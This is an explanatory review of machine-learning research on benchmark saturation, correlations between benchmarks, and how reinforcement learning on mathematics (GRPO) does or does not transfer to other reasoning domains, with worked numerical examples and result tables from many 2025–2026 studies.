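Very large tests would have dominated the results, so Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. With an effective size of 100, the uncertainty is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and saturation is 0.82, which counts as high. With the full 10,000, R is 4.5 and saturation is close to zero. When they used full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure that depends on this choice, and comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

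Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula accounts for uncertainty, which falls as the number of questions rises. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

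Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single benchmark changes that group's saturated share by 25 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real benefit from keeping test data private.

Keeping test answers private seems to have limits. GLUE did this for four of its nine tasks, and systems still passed the human average in little more than a year. Private answers prevent a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar questions.

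Saturation can also reflect progress, since leading models that all score close to the maximum on a valid test have probably mastered the task. But the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test can count as saturated when the leading models all do equally badly.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Different tests tend to rank models similarly, even if most of the tests are narrow and many are saturated. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

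These figures are probably somewhat inflated. Some tests include models released many years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Agreement could be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI uses this agreement to put models on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the whole collection of scores. In simplified form,

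expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

where a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two more units of capability bring it to 88%, and another two to 98%. The same improvement is worth 38 points in the middle of the range and 10 near the top, so Epoch AI can keep comparing models after individual tests have saturated.

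The scale's units have no natural meaning, because the modelling assumptions set their size. In his 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the single weighted sum of test scores that best explains the differences between models. This sum explains about half of the variance and gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics. Many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

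One explanation is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

The two worlds can produce the same scores. Suppose that in the contingent world a company releases three models. For each of mathematics, law and programming, it puts one unit of effort into the first model, two into the second and three into the third. Each unit adds 10 points in its own subject and nothing elsewhere. The first model then scores 10 in every subject, the second 20 and the third 30. Scores in any two subjects are perfectly correlated, and a mathematics test alone would correctly predict the results in law.

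If the company instead spends the third model's whole budget of nine units on mathematics, the new model scores 90 in mathematics and 0 in law and programming. The mathematics test ranked the first three models correctly because the company had trained them broadly, but it no longer indicates general ability once the company trains for that test alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a causal failure, because raising the mathematics score doesn't itself raise ability in the other subjects.

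In the deep world, the same nine units would have raised all three scores. So a high correlation between benchmarks is a good reason to use one of them as a quick check on a broadly trained model, but it doesn't imply that training for that one will improve the others.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second dimension of its data, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working independently on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the dimension is borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to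 buy if skills transferred freely. The early success of next-word prediction is some evidence for the deep world. Only training experiments can show which world is closer to the truth for a given subject.

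## Training on mathematics and what it carries over, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, most experiments on this question have trained models on mathematics. Its problems are clearly stated and usually have one correct answer, often a single number, so a program can mark millions of attempts without human help. This clarity made mathematics a popular proxy for reasoning, as Huan, Li and colleagues explain in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Math problems also range from school arithmetic to questions that nobody has answered, so developers can keep finding ones that their latest model solves only some of the time.

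In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite findings that learning to solve mathematical problems improves people's general reasoning, and ask whether it does the same for language models. Chess gives some reason for doubt, because machines came to play it well without general ability.

OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both models write long solutions before they answer, checking intermediate results and trying another approach when one fails. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the large gains of such models in mathematics and programming mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. DeepSeek also showed that developers can apply this training directly to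 a base model, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Long solutions emerge even though the reward doesn't depend on length or self-checking. Many people concluded that language models could now discover new ways of reasoning on their own, much as AlphaZero had discovered chess openings.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model generates several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the words in above-average answers more likely and the words in below-average answers less likely.

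Take the earlier train problem (14:40 plus 95 minutes) and suppose the model answers 16:15, 16:05, 15:35 and 16:25. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each answer a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same weight.

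If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A right answer therefore counts for more when right answers are rare. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only sometimes, so a subject with no upper limit on difficulty suits them.

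Most versions also use clipping, which limits how far one step can move the model. With a typical setting, the formula stops pushing a word's probability once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%, so a word that started at 10% could go up to about 12.8% or down to about 8%.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, all of them strong at mathematics, on 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks covered mathematics. Four covered other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams), and four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions about format. For each model they calculated a Transferability Index:

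index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

If training raises a model's mathematics scores by 50% on average and its scores on other reasoning tasks by 10%, the index for those other tasks is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at those tasks.

The paper lists indices for 15 models. All nine trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. The two groups differed less on other reasoning tasks, because all but one of the fine-tuned models also improved on those.

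However, all six reinforcement learning models started as base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from ones that could already hold a conversation and follow instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose. Two versions of General-Reasoner allow a fairer comparison because they share a base model and a set of questions. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the reinforcement learning version had an index of 39 and the fine-tuned version had an index of −57.

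Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison, training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the right answer. The other was trained with GRPO.

| Average score on four tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
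| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

In this experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly improved other kinds of reasoning. Nearly all of the gain in other reasoning from supervised fine-tuning came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5.

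The base model's ACPBench score is doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured 54.3 for the same model on the same benchmark, so Huan and colleagues' marking program may have failed to read many of its answers. With 54.3 in the formula, the index for reinforcement learning on other reasoning drops from about 80 to about 14, which still indicates positive transfer, but much smaller than the gain in mathematics.

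The comparison also used the same problems for both methods but did not match the amount of training. Reinforcement learning ran for 140 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.1 million answers. The fine-tuned copy made one and a half passes through at most 47,000 solutions.

Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it works on answers that the model already tends to give. Huan and colleagues compared the trained models' responses to a request for a resignation email. The reinforcement learning model's chosen word had a different rank in the base model at 14 places, compared with 158 for the fine-tuned model. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution.

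Imitation can carry over to other reasoning, though, if the solutions are long enough. Zhou and colleagues studied s1.1, a model trained on 1,000 long, self-checking solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. It beat the model it started from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on five of six tests of general reasoning and programming. They then had GPT-4o shorten the same solutions and trained the starting model on the shortened ones. The resulting model did worse than the starting model on five of the six tests.

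LIMO, which was trained on only 817 long mathematical solutions, improved on all six. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%, and its answers to them became about four times as long. LIMO can hardly have learned much new mathematics or logic from so few examples, but it seems to have learned to work for longer and check the result. This helps with logic puzzles but not with emails, which fits Huan and colleagues' finding that LIMO had an index of 17 on other reasoning tasks and −7 on tasks that need little reasoning. The trouble with short solutions was not specific to mathematics, since Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on three collections of code and general reasoning problems also helped with only a few tasks.

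Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, give an extreme example of imitation harming a related ability. They taught a small Qwen model to find counterexamples to false theorems. The original model correctly recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true. After imitating 1,000 counterexamples it recognised none, because it had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whatever the statement. Reinforcement learning, again only on false statements, then raised the figure to 65% with an all-or-nothing reward, but to only 34% with a reward that gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. Both versions found valid counterexamples half the time, so their scores on the training target did not reveal this difference.

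### The same problems, two models

Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' project to train two models with GRPO, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 tests. Across all 14, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten.

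| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
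| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

One of Qwen's failures on the tool test shows how training that improves mathematics can harm other skills. The prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen wrote one correct call to a fact-finding tool and stopped. Afterwards, it wrote the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grading program marked the answer wrong.

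The comparison between the models is harder to interpret because Gemma had already had further training after text prediction, so the models differed in more than who made them. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, which is too little to expect much improvement on anything else.

Even the results for Qwen vary between studies, so one training run is weak evidence about any single test. In Huan and colleagues' run, reinforcement learning slightly raised the score for following instructions and added five points on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements. Cheng and colleagues used the same base model and nearly the same problems, but both scores fell by almost seven points.

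Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the larger Qwen model's solutions, with mixed results compared with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen solved 63.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning, and scored nearly nine points higher in science. But its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 22.0. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, perhaps because another company's model had written the solutions. Some scores fell to exactly zero, which suggests answers in the wrong form more than lost knowledge.

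Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to Qwen's scores during reinforcement learning on mathematics. On the simpler curve, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 13 points on the mathematics test AIME 2024, 10.5 on the planning test ACPBench and 3 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Training on mathematics improved planning much faster than programming in this run. When the researchers trained for longer, the curves predicted the mathematics scores more reliably than the planning or programming scores.

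### Reweighting strategies

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as two stages, in which the model picks a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents similarly. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training eventually removes every strategy that the training problems don't favour and divides the freed probability among the remaining strategies in proportion to what they had before.

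Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B. Their combined probability was 0.8, so A rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, while C falls to 0. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% on a task that needs B and falls from 20% to 0% on a task that needs C.

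By the same calculation, training can lower one model's success rate on a task and raise another's, even if both start at the same rate. This example adds a fourth strategy, D, which training doesn't favour, and a task that either B or C can solve. A model that starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D solves the task 40% of the time before training and 37.5% afterwards. A model that starts with 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 also solves it 40% of the time before training, but 75% afterwards.

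In this account, supervised fine-tuning removes more strategies, because it keeps only those that appear in the worked solutions. If every solution uses A, the model loses B as well as C, even though B would have worked just as well.

The researchers tested the idea on 240 questions, collecting 16 answers to each from Qwen before training and 16 after. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers had used. In one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search.

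This doesn't show that the faster search was new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The theory's bigger weakness is that it explains results better than it predicts them. To forecast how mathematics training will affect legal reasoning, for example, a developer would have to know which strategies legal questions need and how often the model already uses them.

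### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only reweights strategies that a model already has, its gains are elicitation. Researchers have tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

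With p = 1%, that is 1% for a single attempt but 92% for 256 attempts.

Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. If the trained model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second, Pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. The base models also assigned a high probability to the trained models'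 solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced them.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one valid solution. Programming gives stronger evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

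They also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It stayed well above its base model however many attempts both had. They conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers practised it then, could not. This complicates the lesson from Huan and colleagues, because imitation damages other skills more but may also add more new reasoning.

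Training can be very useful even if it only draws out abilities a model already has. One correct answer among 256 doesn't solve a problem unless someone can pick it out. Training that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% makes a model usable where nobody can check hundreds of answers.

Later results show that coverage doesn't always shrink. Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen followed the pattern Yue and colleagues found, with Pass@1 rising from 15.7% to 33.5% and Pass@1024 falling from 90% to 83%. But on AIME 2025, Pass@1024 rose from 77% to 83%. Each change in Pass@1024 amounts to two or fewer problems out of 30, so neither means much.

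The result on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, is more impressive. After Qwen was trained on mathematics alone, its Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, but its Pass@1 fell.

Yet wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. If a strategy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 1,024 attempts is about 10%. If the rate rises to once in 500, the chance becomes 87%, and the problem looks newly solvable even though the model could always have solved it. Similarly, lower coverage doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Pass@N measures what a model can do within N attempts, but both sides have sometimes treated it as a measure of what the model can do at all.

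Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In the 2025 study ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning widens coverage. Training length alone can't explain the difference, because Pass@256 kept falling as training continued in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It tracked individual problems during training and found that the model learned to solve some but lost the ability to solve others. The paper attributes these losses to overtraining. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it could not solve at the start, its Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. If this holds more widely, the narrowing comes largely from the choice of problems and is not inherent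 to reinforcement learning.

Another reply is that a combination of old skills can itself be a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the separate steps of a solution until the model can complete chains of steps it could not complete before. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it about 12% of the time. One could call this elicitation, since the base model could already do every step, but it would not have solved the problem in any realistic number of attempts.

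Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training mostly amplifies tendencies that appear in its earliest stages, and interprets this as support for the view that training elicits existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were missing early in training and clearly active by the end. These findings could all be true of one model if training mostly amplifies existing tendencies but also adds a few new features.

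A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches a similar compromise, concluding that reinforcement learning makes the base model more reliable on tasks it can already do and may bring out new behaviour on tasks it can almost do. BoxNet fits this description reasonably well.

### One example and random rewards

Some of the strongest evidence for elicitation comes from training with almost no information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Almost every other problem they tried on its own raised the score by about 30 points or more, including one about wind pressure on a sail.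 The sail problem wasn't hard for the model, which could usually do everything except the final cube root, and the answer in the key was slightly wrong (12.8, when the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7).

Training on the sail problem alone also raised scores in geometry and number theory, which a single algebra problem can't teach. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to format, meaning that the model learned to present its answers in the way the marking program required. They found that format also accounts for much of the gain from training on the full set of problems, but that some of the gain from the sail problem remained after they allowed for format.

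In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. If one problem is enough, the size of a larger mathematics collection may contribute little to transfer. The model's knowledge of chemistry must have come from earlier training on varied text.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

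The review sets out three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, which limits increases and decreases differently, can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards are noise. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well.

The second explanation is contamination. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards may simply have helped Qwen recall what it had seen. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen team also acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report, because the MATH benchmark's training and test sets are very similar.

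The third view is that clipping is too weak to explain the effect, and that any sufficiently strong model can gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) partly supports a broader version of this idea. It trained models with random rewards on meaningless text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the text. The prompt alone can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

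These explanations can all be partly right, but contamination matters most for judging the other evidence. Many of the experiments on training with mathematics use Qwen models and report MATH500 scores, a combination in which even a meaningless reward can look effective. Results from other models or newer tests therefore deserve more weight. Correct rewards have also produced gains on a model other than Qwen. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's MATH500 score from 46% to 59%.

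The main experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, after the researchers had removed 2022 and 2023 exam problems from the training data. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' top-ranked words differed. These substitutions changed only about 4% of positions but raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

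That looks like elicitation because the base model wrote 96% of each solution, but the other 4% depended on what the trained model had learned. When Zhang and colleagues began with "Alright" and then used the base model's first choice where the two models disagreed, the score reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't match the trained model's choices either. The base model could carry out most of a good solution, but training had improved its decisions about what to do next.

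## One training domain compared with several, 2025 to 2026

Training a model on mathematics often improves other kinds of reasoning, but training it on a mixture of subjects might improve them more for the same effort. Since mid-2025, several groups have tested this by training copies of the same model, some on a single domain and others on several at once.

A fair test would hold the total amount of training fixed. For example, one copy of a model could train on 18,000 mathematics questions and another on 3,000 questions in each of six subjects. Most studies compare training on 3,000 mathematics questions with training on the same 3,000 plus 15,000 from other subjects. That shows whether the other subjects help or hurt, but not whether they help more than another 15,000 mathematics questions would.

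### Mathematics, programming and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on three domains: mathematics, programming and puzzles. The mathematics data consisted of 10,000 general problems and 10,000 Countdown problems, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. There were 12,000 programming problems and 7,800 puzzles, which were logic grids and "knights and knaves", where the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth.

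Training on the general mathematics problems raised the average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1%. Most of the increase came from a logic-grid test on which the base model had scored 0.3%. The Instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, scored 31.5% on that test before the mathematics training and 29.7% after. The base model therefore probably learned more about presenting answers than about solving grids. The transfer to knights and knaves puzzles looks more real, since the Instruct version's score on them rose from 10% to 25%.

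The harm to programming also comes partly from format. After training on Countdown alone, the average programming score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. But after training on the general problems, the score on HumanEval rose from 70% to 82%, while the score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell from 65% to 39%. In a separate check, a model trained on knights and knaves scored 3%, 52% or 64% on MBPP, depending on which standard wording surrounded each question. Changing the wording therefore affected the score more than most changes of training domain did.

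When trained on all three domains together, the model averaged 56.6% over seven tests, compared with 50.7% when trained on puzzles alone, the best single domain. But the mixed run used far more compute. Under the settings Li and colleagues give, a full mixed run would generate about 3.8 million answers and a full puzzle run about 1 million.

### Which domains need their own data

A model seems to improve in some subjects whichever domain it trains on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compiled Guru, a collection of 92,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from each domain separately, and on all 18,000 together, stopping each run when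 its scores levelled off.

Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training questions came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little without training questions from the same domain. The model trained on a mixture of the domains did about as well in each one as the model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture had six times as many questions, so this result mainly shows that adding the other domains did little harm.

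Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that base models were trained on so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reinforcement learning brings out those abilities, while in less familiar domains the models would have to learn new ones. This is plausible but hard to check, because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training text. Difficulty also mattered, as training on other domains readily raised scores on easier mathematics tests such as MATH500 but raised AIME scores much less.

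Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar asymmetry after training Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes through 5,000 questions per domain. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised scores on those puzzles by 77 points, but training on any of the other domains raised them by only 4 to 13 points.

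Mathematics may be a poor choice of single target. *Transferability for General Reasoning* compared six training domains, each with a budget of 1,000 questions and two passes. Training on tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. The paper ranks mathematics among the least transferable of the six. An even mixture of domains beat training on any one domain on every test, but the paper gives the budget only for the single-domain runs, so the mixture may have had more training.

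Performance on open-ended requests, such as most chat, is also hard to improve by training on other domains. Yin and colleagues found that gains on these requests required a reward model, while training with an answer checker plateaued whichever prompts it used. Their chat-trained model nearly matched their mathematics-trained one in mathematics and programming.

Training on harder problems in one domain can also reduce transfer to others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for up to 200 steps on either ordinary mathematics problems or mainly difficult ones. The difficult set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, so a developer checking only mathematics scores would have chosen it, but it left the HumanEval score at 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

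### The order of training

Developers who train a model on one subject after another have to choose an order. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. When they reversed the training order, it scored 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science.

Training on mathematics, science and logic one after another gave average scores from 56.3% for the worst order to 70.0% for the best. Mixing the three gave 71.9% and didn't require finding the right order first. In mathematics, however, the best order scored higher, at 84.0% compared with 80.4% for the mixture. Yang and colleagues don't explain why order matters so much, so a developer with other subjects would have to run similar tests.

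### One mixture against a set of specialists

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, that could already follow instructions. From each model they trained five specialists, one each for mathematics, science, programming, following detailed instructions and using software tools. A single run on all five domains used about 60% as much compute as the five specialists together, or three times as much as the average specialist.

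The table compares these results with those of Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. In each cell, the first number is the score of a specialist in that subject and the second is the score of the mixture. (The mixture's programming score in the first column is calculated from the study's averages.)

| Tested on | Li and colleagues, 7B | Yang and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 8B |
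|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.5 / 49.8 | 82.8 / 80.4 | 55.4 / 56.0 | 39.6 / 46.5 |
| Science | – | 38.3 / 40.0 | 62.2 / 61.1 | 52.5 / 54.5 |
| Programming | 74.0 / 73.6 | – | 63.6 / 64.0 | 50.9 / 50.9 |
| Logic and puzzles | 62.0 / 49.7 | 88.1 / 95.4 | – | – |
| Following instructions | – | – | 69.4 / 62.9 | 65.9 / 60.9 |
| Using tools | – | – | 72.2 / 71.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 |

Models trained on a mixture of domains usually scored close to specialists trained only on the domain being tested, and sometimes beat them. In mathematics, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture led the specialist by seven points, even though its training set had about 22,000 mathematics questions and the specialist's had 38,000. The mixed run was longer overall, so some of that lead may come from extra training.

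The model that Li and colleagues trained on a mixture of domains lost the most on puzzles, where it trailed the specialist by 12 points. Wu and colleagues saw the largest loss in instruction following. They found that mathematics, science and programming reinforce one another, but instruction following gains almost nothing from the other domains. A mixture therefore improves instruction following roughly in proportion to its share of the questions, which was 19%.

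They also tried merging the specialists without further training. For each parameter, they added up the changes that training had made in the five specialists, then added 60% of the total to the original value. For example, a parameter might start at 1.00 and move to 1.02 in mathematics training and 1.03 in science training, with no change in the other three. The merged value is 1.00 + 0.6 × (0.02 + 0.03) = 1.03, which is further from the original than mathematics training alone moved it. If only the instruction specialist changes a parameter, the merged model keeps 60% of that change.

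The merged models beat the mathematics specialists on AIME at both sizes, but kept only about 57% to 66% of the specialists' gain on the harder instruction test. Training on one target at a time and merging afterwards is therefore a viable alternative to training on a mixture, although the developer still has to train every specialist.

With 32 attempts per AIME problem, neither the mixed nor the merged models solved more problems than the model they started from.

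These tests also cover the same domains as the training mixtures, while general reasoning requires success in unfamiliar ones. Larger models trained on the full Guru collection give some evidence about unfamiliar domains. Guru-7B averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mainly on mathematics. But 15 of the 17 tests belong to Guru's own domains, including some with the largest gaps. On logic-grid puzzles, for example, Guru-7B scored 39% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 1%.

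Cheng, Hao and colleagues treat the other two tests as unseen domains. On LiveBench, the 32-billion-parameter Guru model scored 34.3%, compared with 28.8% and 28.3% for two mathematics models. On the second test, which measures instruction following, it scored far higher than one of those models and about the same as the other. These results modestly favour training on a mixture of domains, though LiveBench includes mathematics and programming, and the models had different training budgets. In mathematics and science, Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than Guru at this size, scoring 47.5% on AIME compared with 34.9%.

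### Puzzles and games as training material

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide more than 100 programs that generate unlimited puzzles and check every answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as carrying out a procedure step by step, raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 46%. But training on algebra slightly lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

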